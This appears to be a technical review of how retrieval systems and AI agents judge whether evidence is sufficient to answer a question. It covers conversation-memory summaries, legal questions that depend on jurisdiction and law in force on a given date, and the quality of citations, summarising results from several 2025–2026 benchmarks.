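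Some of these rejections were probably right, since finding a page doesn't guarantee that the needed sentence reaches the judge. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) looked at HotpotQA questions for which a search had found every listed paragraph. In 27% of them, the program cut out the answer when it shortened the text to fit a length limit. The answer-quality score was 0.20 when that happened and 0.61 when the answer was kept.

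Another weakness is that the system can answer without enough evidence once it runs out of searches. When asked for a historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York, it named the wrong one after its last search, even though the judge had correctly found the evidence insufficient every time. A router should abstain or ask at that point, unless it has another reason to trust the answer.

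### Requiring the stated facts to yield the answer

In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, Zhang and Sun (2026) replace the overall verdict on whether the context is enough with a set of smaller checks. In their system, Certify, a model splits the question into requirements, each for a single fact, before it reads any text. Certify then searches for each requirement separately, and a model reads the passages one at a time and records whether each states the required fact.

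A program then works out what follows from the recorded facts. The requirements form rules of the form "if A and B, then C", called Horn rules. The program starts with the facts stated in the passages. Whenever it has every condition of a rule, it adds the conclusion, and it continues until it can add nothing more. The resulting set is the Horn closure, and the context is sufficient if the answer is in it. The program then removes any passage it doesn't need to derive the answer, and the remaining passages and the derivation form a certificate. If the answer isn't in the closure, the system abstains and reports the unmet requirement.

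Li, Zou and colleagues give a two-step question that shows how the methods compare: "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?"

| Text collected so far | S2G-RAG's judge | Certify |
|---|---|---|
| None | Insufficient. Missing: *Home Alone*, director | Open: who directed *Home Alone*? |
| A sentence naming Chris Columbus as the director | Insufficient. Missing: Chris Columbus, country of birth | Open: in which country was Chris Columbus born? |
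| The same, plus a sentence saying that he was born in the United States | Sufficient | Both facts stated, so the answer follows |

Suppose the second search instead returns a page about Christopher Columbus, the explorer, who was born in Genoa. S2G-RAG relies on its judge to detect the mix-up, while Certify has a specific check for it. Every word of the page's title, apart from any label in parentheses, must appear in the requirement, so "Chris Columbus (filmmaker)" passes and "Christopher Columbus" fails. In one version of the system, a model can accept a passage that fails, but only after confirming that it is about exactly the right person.

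Both methods ignore the model's parametric knowledge, so they would search for Chris Columbus's country of birth even if the model already knew it.

Zhang and Sun prove that Certify's decision to answer is sound if the search finds the needed passages, the requirements are correct, and the model correctly records what each passage states. These conditions often fail. The search found all the needed passages for 95.1% of questions in the 2WikiMultiHopQA test set, but for only 52.8% in Musique. As with any sufficiency test, the certificate shows only that the text states the facts, which may still be false.

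The test of the decision itself pairs each question with a copy for which a needed fact has been deleted from the document collection. It leaves out questions that the models could answer from memory. A system scores a point for answering the original correctly and a point for abstaining on the copy, so one that always abstains scores 50%. The results in the table use Qwen3-8B throughout, except where a row names another model.

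| System | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|
| S2G-RAG method, untrained judge | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| S2G-RAG method, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| Joren and colleagues' prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, on Certify's passages | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Certify | 78.7% | 60.4% |

The comparison puts S2G-RAG at a disadvantage because its trained judge isn't public. With a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in every role, Certify scored 84.4% and 65.4%, compared with 74.3% and 59.9% for the S2G-RAG method.

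The logic itself contributes little on these questions. For a simple chain of facts, the closure amounts to checking that every step has an accepted passage, and this simpler check gave a different decision in at most 6.5% of cases. Certify's lead over the Gemini judge also disappeared when both systems answered from the same full set of passages. Discarding unnecessary passages helped more. On the questions Certify answered, the model was right 80.0% of the time when it read only the certificate, but 56.7% of the time when it read everything the search had found.

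The closure matters more when an answer needs several facts together. For example, working out which of two directors was born later requires both birth dates, but a system that records only that each date bears on the answer can't determine whether it needs one or both. In one case, Zhang and Sun deleted Jean-Paul Salomé's date of birth from the collection. Certify abstained and named that date as the missing fact, while three other systems answered.

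These checks have drawbacks. Certify made 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with 5 to 7 for S2G-RAG. It also abstains on many questions it could have answered. On Musique, it got 30.8% of the answerable questions right, compared with 47.2% for Search-R1, a trained search agent that almost never abstains. Certify's decisions on Musique are better overall than Search-R1's only if at least 19% of the questions are unanswerable.

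Researchers disagree about whether verdicts on whether the evidence is sufficient are reliable enough to end a search. Li, Li and colleagues had people check verdicts made without a reference answer and found them too unreliable, so they used a fixed number of searches instead. Ai and colleagues had a judge score the collected evidence from 0 to 1, and stopped searching at 0.8 or after four rounds. A small trained judge gave better results than a fixed number of rounds, in fewer steps. One group searched personal chat histories and the other scientific papers, so either result may not hold for other uses. A developer can limit the damage from a bad verdict by also setting a maximum number of searches, as Ai and colleagues did.

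### Stored summaries

Agents that work with a user for weeks often keep summaries of earlier conversations instead of the full text. Whoever writes a summary has to decide what to keep before knowing what the user will ask. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with a severe peanut allergy whose summary mentions only "dietary preferences". When the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the summary is on topic but doesn't mention the allergy.

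A summary is therefore enough if it keeps the detail the question needs. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists details that summaries tend to lose: exact values, units, times, negations, and rejected options. If the answer depends on one of these and the summary doesn't state it, the agent should go back to the original.

Zhu and colleagues keep the full log and link every summary to the log pages it came from. A small router reads the question and the retrieved summaries, then either answers or opens the linked pages. For example, when a user asked which books Joanna had recommended to Nate, the summaries included a fantasy series but not its title, so the router opened the linked pages. When another user asked what values John wanted to teach his children, the router could answer from a summary stating that adopting a rescue dog taught them responsibility and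 compassion.

They tested this on 1,540 questions about long conversations, with GPT-4.1 mini as the main model. Accuracy was 75.5% with summaries alone, 87.3% with the full log and 85.1% with the router. The router opened the log for 39% of questions and cut the average response time from 17.2 to 6.8 seconds. The researchers report 54% less input text than with the full log, or 46% if we include the router's own input.

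Summaries alone failed on 378 questions. In 41% of these, the retrieved summaries lacked the needed information, and in 29% they had replaced it with something vaguer, such as "her home country" for Sweden. The router still answered 106 of the 378 questions from summaries, although the summaries contained the answer for only 10 of those 106. The researchers attribute these errors to superficial keyword matches, which show that a summary is on topic but not that it includes the needed detail.

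A more capable model can't recover a detail that is missing from its context. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested a method that assembles fuller evidence for each question, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the answers. Accuracy rose by only 2.1 points on questions where the ordinary memory system had found all the evidence, by 22.0 points where it had found some, and by 47.5 points where it had found none. The pattern was similar with the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

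Rewording can lose details even when the question is already known. When Li, Zou and colleagues replaced their selected sentences with a model's summaries of the search results, the share of exact answers on HotpotQA fell from 43.3% to 36.9%. Storing quotations is therefore safer, at least for names, numbers and conditions.

The agent also has to know that something is missing. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent has little reason to look for removed material if nothing in its context mentions the removal. A summary can also make an open question look settled, because it restates the history in a new voice. A developer can reduce both risks by including a note in each summary on what kinds of detail the summary omits and where to find the original.

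## Checking whether the law in the context is enough

A legal text can give a definite answer to a question and still be the wrong law to apply. The legislature may have changed it, it may apply only in another country, or another provision may create an exception. Such a text counts as sufficient context in the general sense. But legally sufficient context must contain every rule needed to decide the question, and those rules must be in force on the relevant date and binding in the relevant jurisdiction.

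### Six checks on a real provision

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks: "My employer is dismissing me after 14 months. Can I claim unfair dismissal?" The context contains one provision of British law, section 108(1) of the Employment Rights Act 1996. As it appears in *Part X Unfair dismissal* on the UK's official legislation site, the provision denies the right to employees with less than two years' continuous employment at the "effective date of termination". The answer could easily be yes, even though 14 months is too short under this provision.

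The agent should check the jurisdiction first. An earlier copy on the same site, *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 108* (2016), is marked "E+W+S", for England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own rule. *Employment Rights Qualifying Periods*, a list from Northern Ireland's Labour Relations Agency, gives a qualifying period of one year, so a worker in Belfast with 14 months' service would qualify.

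Next, the agent has to find the version of the law in force on the relevant date, which is often not the date of the question. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts the two-year qualifying period for unfair dismissal to six months. *Timing for unfair dismissal reforms confirmed*, a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the shorter period applies if the effective date of termination is on or after 1 January 2027. So the six-month rule covers someone whose notice runs out in January 2027, even if they ask while the two-year rule is still in force. An agent can also apply a new rule too early. The official site shows new provisions before they take effect and labels them "prospective", as its page for the *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) explains. An agent that found the six-month rule there and ignored the label would give the wrong answer about a dismissal in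 November 2026.

The source's legal authority also matters. Statutes and regulations are binding, while guidance only describes them. A government *Factsheet* on the reform gives 1 January 2027 as ministers' intended start date, which they could have changed. The date became law through regulations, SI 2026/559, as Forbes Solicitors (2026) reported in *Employment Rights Act 2025*. Court decisions can also be binding, but generally only on lower courts in the same legal system.

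Official summaries can also be incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes a test of STARA, a system that searches statutes, against a US Department of Labor compilation of unemployment law in all 50 states. STARA's accuracy was 83% by that standard, but it rose to 92% after the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes and found valid provisions that the compilation had left out.

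The agent must then check for later changes. The official site's page for the *Employment Rights Act 1996* may not be fully up to date, and it lists changes that its editors have yet to make. Section 108 has changed about 30 times since 1996, according to an article by the legal scholar James Hand on the UK Labour Law Blog (2026). The qualifying period it sets fell from two years to one in 1999 and returned to two in 2012. About a tenth of the amendments concern the length of the period, and most of the others add or remove exceptions. An old copy can therefore give the right period but the wrong exceptions. The agent also has to check whether a later court has overruled a decision, because the text of the old judgment can't show this.

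Exceptions and definitions are often in other provisions. Section 108(3) lists more than two dozen exceptions, mostly by number. One entry says only "section 103A applies", and a reader has to look up section 103A to learn that this protects whistleblowers, however short their service. Other exceptions don't appear in section 108 at all. The UK Labour Law Blog notes that Parliament created some, including one for workers on zero-hours contracts, through legislation that refers to section 108 without amending its text. Courts have also limited some exceptions. Section 104 protects employees dismissed for asserting a statutory right, but *Spaceman v ISS Mediclean* (2019) established that the right not to be unfairly dismissed doesn't count. Otherwise, anyone could use it to get around the qualifying period.

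The "effective date of termination" is normally the day the notice expires or, if there is no notice, the day the contract ends. But it can be later if the employer gave less than the legal minimum notice, according to *Regulations made that will bring unfair dismissal changes into force*, by the employment advice firm Peninsula. If an employee is entitled to a week's notice and her employer dismisses her without any on 28 December 2026, the extra week moves the date into January 2027, so the six-month rule applies to her.

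The check for missing facts comes last because the other checks show which facts matter. The missing facts here are where the person works, when the job ends, the reason for the dismissal, and whether the person is legally an employee, since the *Factsheet* notes that only employees have this protection.

| Where the employee works | Effective date of termination | Are 14 months enough? |
|---|---|---|
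| England, Wales or Scotland | Up to 31 December 2026 | Only if an exception applies |
| England, Wales or Scotland | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Northern Ireland | Either | Yes, if the one-year period still applies |

The agent can ask for these facts or give a conditional answer that covers each case. L-MARS, a legal research agent, has a judge model work through a similar checklist before answering.

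*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that always asks for the user's location. A small model then decides whether the question lacks key facts. If facts are missing, the system uses a graph of facts and rules in past cases to predict which ones, and asks the user multiple-choice questions about them before it searches for the law. In a blind comparison with GPT-4o and two commercial legal tools, 90 of 100 users preferred this system. They rated its accuracy 4.8 out of 5 and GPT-4o's 3.2, but these ratings measure users' impressions rather than agreement with correct legal answers.

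### What the wrong version costs

Law changes often enough for the date check to matter in ordinary cases. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. They turned 1,670 decisions into test questions. In one experiment, they gave 13 open models the sections of law that the court had relied on, in either the version in force on the day of the decision or the current version. Three LLM judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar exam's marking scheme.

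In a 2014 case, a woman claimed a social security payment as her dead sister's heir. The court rejected the claim because the law at the time did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads the current text will wrongly conclude that she should be paid.

| What has happened to the law since the decision | Questions | Points lost by reading the current text |
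|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| New wording, same rule | 331 | 0.00 |
| New rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

An out-of-date copy therefore does no harm if only the wording has changed. But the amount of changed text doesn't reliably show whether the rule has changed. In Thailand's Bankruptcy Act, an amendment replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed a buyer's protection under section 114. Rule changes lowered scores by 0.21 points even when the edit was smaller than the median. A router has to judge whether the amendment affects the rule that decides the question.

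Checking citations would rarely reveal the mistake, because models cited nearly the same sections whichever version of the law they read. When the rule had changed, reading the current text lowered the citation score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The loss was mostly in the quality of the reasoning. The models reached the court's verdict in 57.6% of answers about amended law with the current text, compared with 59.2% with the right version. For repealed law, the figures were 53.9% and 58.4%. These averages cover mostly weak models, and stronger ones lost more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed law. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with the leading commercial models.

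A program can do part of the date check if the document index stores dates. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues let the models search for the law themselves, limiting the index to the law in force on the day of the decision raised scores by 0.11 points for amended law and 0.47 for repealed law. Models that rarely searched gained almost nothing.

Having the right law doesn't guarantee a right answer. In a separate test on 500 of the questions, 13 commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received the right version of the sections the court had relied on. Depending on the model, they reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of answers.

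### Checking that the provisions yield an answer

A router can separately check whether the provisions it has are enough to derive an answer. In *KoBLEX*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used such a check to build a set of 226 questions on Korean law, each paired with the provisions needed to answer it. They gave GPT-4o a question and some provisions, told it to assume no other legal knowledge, and asked whether the provisions were enough for a complete answer.

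They applied this prompt to subsets of each question's provisions and discarded the question if GPT-4o could answer it without the full set. A second prompt checked that the proposed answer was correct and followed from the full set without unstated assumptions. Of 3,035 draft questions, 95% passed the second check but only 28% the first. Among drafts with two provisions, 24% passed the first check, compared with 4% of those with three.

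These rates may be low because GPT-4o, which also wrote the drafts, added provisions that the questions didn't need, or because it was too ready to accept part of the law as enough. The paper does not test which is right, so the pass rates don't show how accurate the check is. The check did let some bad questions through. Law graduates and students reviewed 280 of the questions that had passed both checks, and 226 remained in the final set. One reason for excluding a question was that its answer depended on earlier court decisions as well as the provisions.

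The check also leaves out most of what makes a context legally sufficient. Lee and colleagues told their experts to answer strictly from the given provisions, even if legal practice might differ. That makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it also means a repealed or foreign provision can pass the check. Section 108(1) alone would probably pass for the employee with 14 months' service, because it gives a clear "no". A router should therefore use this check alongside checks for jurisdiction, date and exceptions.

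### Recognising that a provision is missing

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests more directly whether models notice that they need more law. The model sees a question sent to a Korean legal aid service, along with one or more provisions. It must then choose the most important further provision to consult from three options, or a fourth option stating that no additional reference is needed.

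In one question, a retired worker whose former employer is bankrupt and owes retirement pay asks whether to claim it through the bankruptcy procedure or as an "estate claim". The model receives Article 475 of the bankruptcy act, which provides that estate claims are payable at any time but doesn't establish that retirement pay is an estate claim. For that, the model needs Article 473, which defines the category and is one of the options.

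The test has 279 questions of three kinds:

- In 49 sufficient cases, the model receives all the provisions it needs.
- In 107 partial cases, it receives some of them, and one of the missing provisions is among the options.
- In 123 insufficient cases, it receives a plausible but wrong provision, and a provision it needs is among the options.

To find misleading provisions, the researchers started with 205 consultations and removed those whose answers relied on court decisions, which left 118. They treated the provisions cited in the experts' answers as correct, and used GPT-5 to confirm that these provisions alone led to the expert's conclusion. They then found 731 other provisions that court decisions cited alongside the correct ones. GPT-5 answered each question using one of these instead, and the researchers kept the 370 that reversed its conclusion from "possible" to "impossible" or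 the other way round. Only 22 consultations had usable misleading provisions, and all 279 questions are variations on these. The researchers reviewed every question by hand. Because they kept only provisions that had misled GPT-5, the test may be harder for GPT-5 than for other models.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices. "Minimal" and "low" are settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

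| Model | Sufficient | Partial | Insufficient | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 88.5 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5, low | 97.3 | 65.1 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 100.0 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 99.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 87.8 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 32.7 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 67.7 |

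GPT-5 at low effort and Qwen3-30B Instruct have opposite biases. GPT-5 was almost always right when the context contained enough law, but it made the wrong choice in 35% of partial cases, where a provision was missing. Qwen requested an unneeded provision in 33 of the 49 sufficient cases, yet it was the best model at finding the missing provision in partial cases. If used to decide when to retrieve, Qwen would often retrieve needlessly, while GPT-5 would rarely do so but might stop too early.

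The overall score doesn't show this difference because the law in the context is enough for only 18% of the questions. A model that always requested another provision could still score 82%. Developers who use this kind of test should check the score for each type of case separately.

GPT-5's 35% is only an upper limit on its rate of false confidence. A model can fail a partial case by choosing "no additional reference" or by choosing the wrong provision, and a model that chooses the wrong provision has still treated the law in the context as insufficient. The paper does not report how often each mistake occurred. Even "no additional reference" is ambiguous, because the option's full wording also covers cases where none of the listed provisions is appropriate. A model could choose it after judging that it needed a provision that wasn't listed.

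More reasoning usually made the models worse at partial cases. GPT-5 fell from 71.7% to 65.1%, and Qwen3-30B Instruct fell from 75.7% to 72.0% when told to reason step by step. Gemini improved slightly. Jung and colleagues suggest that related law in the prompt leads a model to fill in the missing rule from its parametric knowledge and conclude too early. GPT-5's results fit this explanation because it did no worse on insufficient cases, where the supplied provision was wrong.

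To test the idea, they put unrelated Chinese legal questions before the prompt, on the theory that extra text makes a model rely less on its parametric knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy on partial cases rose by up to 4.4% at low effort, while random strings had almost no effect. The evidence is weak because that gain amounts to at most about five questions. A model that fills in the missing rule correctly may still answer the user's question correctly, even though the test marks its choice as wrong.

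The questions come from only 22 consultations, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5's drop in partial cases is about seven questions, which could all come from one or two consultations. The test also gives the model a list that includes the missing provision, whereas an agent has to work out what to search for.

The sufficiency questions come from one civil-law system, in which written codes are the main source of law, and the researchers excluded every consultation that relied on court decisions. The results therefore don't show whether a model would notice a missing precedent, which matters especially in common-law countries such as England and the United States. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and those of late 2026 may do better.

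### Choosing between the old rule and the new one

Another part of CALRK-Bench tests whether models can work out which version of the law applies. Each of its 100 questions summarises a court case and describes an earlier or later change in the law. The model must choose when the act and the trial would have to happen for a court to reach a similar conclusion. In one question, a court convicts a doctor of performing an abortion, and the Constitutional Court later strikes down the law. The trial date alone doesn't settle such cases, because a court may have to apply an old rule to an old act, or a ruling may cancel a law retroactively.

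| Model | Old rule applies | New rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, low | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 6.0% | 56.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. Three of the models scored far below that when the old rule applied, so they were consistently choosing dates when it didn't apply. More reasoning helped a lot here, although it had made GPT-5 worse at noticing missing provisions. Most of GPT-5's gain came from raising its reasoning effort from minimal to low. A router that checks the date with a quick, cheap model call may therefore get it badly wrong.

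Only eight of these questions involve an ordinary amendment like the one to section 108. Another 44 concern laws that the Constitutional Court struck down, and the remaining 48 concern precedents that courts changed.

In a further 100 questions, the model had to explain why courts began to reach a different conclusion. Gemini at low effort gave the right reason in 90.5% of cases where the legislation had changed or lost its force, but in only 44.9% of cases where a court had explicitly changed a precedent. It often attributed the change to a shift in social values instead. GPT-5, also at low effort, scored 71.4% and 53.9%. An agent that relies on a court decision should therefore search for later decisions that cite it, because the model may not identify a change of precedent even when the prompt describes its effect.

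## Deciding whether a legal answer needs a retrieved source

An agent can retrieve law to get the answer right or to give the reader an authority to check. One search often does both, but sometimes only the reader's need for an authority justifies it. Suppose someone asks whether a contract in English law needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something in return. It does, unless the contract is a deed, and a large model will almost certainly get this right without a search. That may be enough for a curious student, but a solicitor who wants to make the point in a letter to the other side needs a case to cite. The agent should then retrieve one, even though the search won't change the answer.

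*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports that particular claim for the right jurisdiction, date and court. It is not enough for the claim to sound plausible or carry a real citation.

The threshold for retrieving still applies, but an answer now counts as right only when the reader can open a source that supports it. That puts p close to zero for any answer the model gives from its training alone. The model may recall the name of a real case, but without the text it can't confirm what the court decided. With p set to zero, the rule is to retrieve when f, now the chance that a search finds a supporting source, is greater than c/L. When someone will act on the advice, L is large, so even a modest chance of finding support justifies a search.

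A legal agent can also reach the right answer through faulty legal reasoning. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to check the full reasoning of 18 legal agents on questions about Chinese law. On average, 68% of an agent's correct answers to objective questions came with reasoning that contained at least one substantive legal error, such as a misapplied provision or a missed exception. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers kept only objective questions that six models had failed on every attempt.

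### Which answers become more accurate

Yuan and Wang (2026), in *L-MARS*, measured accuracy and citations separately. Their system turns the question into search queries, searches the web, and writes an answer with citations. In its multi-turn version, a judge model reads the search results before the system answers, and makes four checks:

- **Factual support:** does the evidence support an answer?
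- **Jurisdiction:** does it come from the right place?
- **Time:** does it cover the right date?
- **Contradiction:** do the sources conflict?

If the evidence fails a check, the judge returns "insufficient" with notes on what to look for, and the system searches again. The loop ends when the evidence passes every check or the system reaches its search limit, which was three in the citation test described below. The system then answers with the evidence it has.

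The judge prompt that Yuan and Wang print for bar exam questions is much narrower. The judge only has to check whether at least one result contains a specific legal rule that directly addresses the issue, and the prompt doesn't mention jurisdiction, dates or contradictions. The bar exam results therefore don't show how well the four checks work. Such evidence would be useful because CALRK-Bench found that models often fail to identify a missing provision.

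Yuan and Wang tested accuracy on two very different sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 594 from past US bar exams | GPT-4o-mini | 55.2% | 55.9% or 54.4%, depending on the search service |
| 50 on recent US law (LegalSearchQA) | GPT-5.4-mini | 84% | 90–92%, depending on the system |

With one search service, the model got four more bar exam questions right than without search, and with the other it got five fewer, so retrieval made no real difference. These questions mostly test whether the candidate can apply a settled rule, or an exception to it, to a set of facts. Reading whole pages instead of short excerpts didn't help either. On a sample of 50 questions, accuracy stayed at 64%, while search time rose from less than one second to 30.

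Yuan and Wang wrote the LegalSearchQA questions in March 2026, and the right answers depend on law or regulations from 2024 to 2026. In one example, a model without retrieval answered that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety was still in force, although President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. Step-by-step reasoning led to the same mistake, going from the correct premise that executive orders don't expire on their own to the conclusion that this one still applied. In another example, the model gave the 2025 standard deduction for a single taxpayer as $15,350 instead of $15,750.

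The gain on LegalSearchQA is only three or four questions out of 50, which could be chance. GPT-5.4-mini had probably learned much of this "recent" law in training. The older GPT-4o-mini gained far more. It improved by 61.5 percentage points on tax and financial regulation and 44.4 on technology and privacy, but by 12.5 on criminal, drug and state law. Yuan and Wang suggest that the model had already learned about many of the events in that last group from the news. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible. The need for retrieval depends on whether the law changed after the model's training and, if it changed before, on how widely people wrote about it.

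Retrieval also helps when the user wants the exact words of the law. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide at each step whether to search Chinese statutes and judicial interpretations, search past cases, or stop. Of the answers to 500 questions that asked for the text of a provision, 364 scored higher with retrieval. Without retrieval, the model gave an old version of Article 14 of China's Consumer Rights Protection Law that lacked the clause protecting personal information. It also gave Article 32 of the law on sole proprietorships when asked for Article 36. With retrieval, the system got both right.

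The benefit of retrieval varied across wider sets of tasks. On LawBench, a collection of Chinese legal tasks, the full system scored 57.4, while a trained model without retrieval scored 26.2. On LexEval, another collection, the scores were 56.5 and 55.5. The paper does not explain why retrieval helped so much more on LawBench.

Legal-R1 searched 1.2 to 1.7 times on average for tasks that tested knowledge and understanding, and 3.1 to 4.3 times for reasoning, drafting and consultation. On LawBench, it scored higher when it chose how many times to search than when it had to search exactly once (54.0) or exactly three times (54.7), although the fixed-search versions also used different prompts. Pang and colleagues don't report whether the extra searches improved the answers to the harder tasks.

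*GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that retrieved sources would improve legal answers much. The study used 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law, in which the candidate must write a complete legal opinion. The facts of a case are about 900 words long and cite four provisions on average, while the reference solution cites 52, so the candidate must work out which law applies. Three LLMs graded each opinion from 0 to 100 against the reference solution.

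To test whether models struggle more with finding the law or applying it, the researchers gave seven models the full text of the provisions cited in the reference solution, except for the 9% missing from their collection. Scores rose by only 2 to 6 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the seven, went from 43.8 to 47.9. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 without any retrieval, but the researchers didn't test it with the provisions. At least for the weaker models, most of the difficulty lies in applying the law.

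Real searches did worse, finding between 3.5% and 24% of the provisions in the reference solution, depending on the method, and adding at most 4.1 points. For three of the seven models, no search method gave a statistically significant gain. One problem is that statutes seldom contain the names of the legal doctrines that a case raises. These doctrinal terms appeared in 0.39% of the statute passages and 38.5% of court decisions.

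Having a model list the provisions it thought relevant and then looking them up found 9.0% of the needed provisions with a limit of ten passages, compared with 3.5% for a basic text search, although text search was slightly better for state law. An agent can therefore use its parametric knowledge to decide where to look, even when it shouldn't rely on that knowledge for the provision's content.

The improvement came from the text of the provisions. When the researchers gave three of the models only the names of the right provisions, scores barely changed. This result also makes it less concerning that the prompts with and without provisions contained different instructions. A larger concern is that no human examiner graded the essays.

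A search can nearly answer a legal question that depends on a current figure or the wording of a provision. If the hard part is applying a rule to the facts, the agent still has most of the work to do after finding the right text. The search may also fail to find that text. In a test reported by *LRAS* (2026), a model searched on 202 of the 705 legal questions it had failed, and the search corrected 58, so f was about 0.29 for the questions it searched.

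### Whether the sources support the answer

Retrieval changed the citations in the German essays more than the grades. When supplied with the right provisions, GPT-oss-120B cited 36% of them, up from 15%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash cited 41%, up from 26%. These figures measure only whether an essay cited a provision, and a reader also needs to know whether the provision supports the claim.

Yuan and Wang examined this in answers to 100 of the bar exam questions, this time written by GPT-5.4-mini. They split each answer into separate factual claims. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each claim with the source cited for it. From its verdicts they calculated two figures:

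- Precision is the share of cited claims that the source fully supports.
- Recall is the share of all claims, cited or not, that have a fully supporting source.

Citation F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For example, L-MARS made 621 claims. It cited sources for 538 of them, and the cited sources fully supported 147. Precision is 147/538 = 0.27, recall is 147/621 = 0.24, and F1 is 0.25.

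In the table, a citation "falls short" if the source supports only part of the claim, doesn't support it at all, or won't open.

| System | Right answers | Claims fully supported | Citation falls short | No citation | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 74% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0 |
| One search | 71% | 11% | 55% | 34% | 0.13 |
| L-MARS, up to three searches | 76% | 24% | 63% | 13% | 0.25 |
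| L-MARS with link repair | 69% | 23% | 40% | 37% | 0.29 |

The judge loop nearly doubled citation F1 compared with a single search. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.19. The differences in correct answers could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions.

Still, barely a quarter of L-MARS's citations fully supported the claim. The loop produced many more supported claims than a single search, but also more citations that did not fully support their claims. How much the judge contributed is also unclear. L-MARS averaged 2.66 searches out of a possible three, so it must have run all three on at least 66% of the questions. A system that always searched three times might have done as well.

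Link repair checks the citations after the system has drafted its answer and replaces links that don't work. It cut the share of claims with dead links from 2.4% to 0.9%. But it also deleted citations it couldn't replace, so more claims ended up without one. Its gain in F1 over ordinary L-MARS could be due to chance.

These figures depend on an automatic checker that often disagreed with the one person who checked its work. That annotator labelled 65 of the claims, using another model to help find relevant passages. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46 for whether the source supported the claim, below the minimum of 0.55 that Yuan and Wang had set in advance. With three categories instead of two, kappa was only 0.22. Much of the disagreement was over whether a page would open. Of 20 pages that the checker had reached, 15 wouldn't open for the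 annotator. The comparison between systems is more trustworthy than the scores, because the same checker graded every system.

On the recent-law questions, a single search was enough to get fairly good citations, with a citation F1 of 0.75 compared with 0.72 for L-MARS. GPT-5.4-mini with its built-in web search matched the single-search system's 90% accuracy, but its citation F1 was only 0.22. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this difference.

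*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires an answer to be both correct and properly sourced. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions on US law, each with a list of points that the answer must contain, including the authorities it must cite. An answer fails if it misses one point or includes one invalid link. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, passed on 42.9% of questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. Across the models, removing the search tools lowered the pass rate by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

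Some of that drop must come from the citation requirement, so the drop overstates how much retrieval improved the legal conclusions. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 earned 63% of the available marks without tools and 85% with them. Its answers without tools got much of the law right but were seldom both complete and possible for a lawyer to check.

Making more searches did not guarantee success. One sample question asked whether a Virginia haulage company could stop paying rent on leased trailers that had broken down. The models made between 19 and 174 tool calls, and the five with full marks made between 37 and 45. Kimi K2.6 made 174 and covered every required point, but failed because it cited no authority. Across the full set of questions, Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls per question, while Kimi averaged 112 and passed only 15.5% of them. These comparisons are between different models, so they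 don't show how searching more or less would affect the same model.

A search may also return several similar authorities but not the right one. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do in this situation, using 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of five options describes what the court cited the case for, or answer "none of these". In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right option with a similar one from another case. In those passages, six LLMs still chose one of the five options between 38% and 86% of the time.

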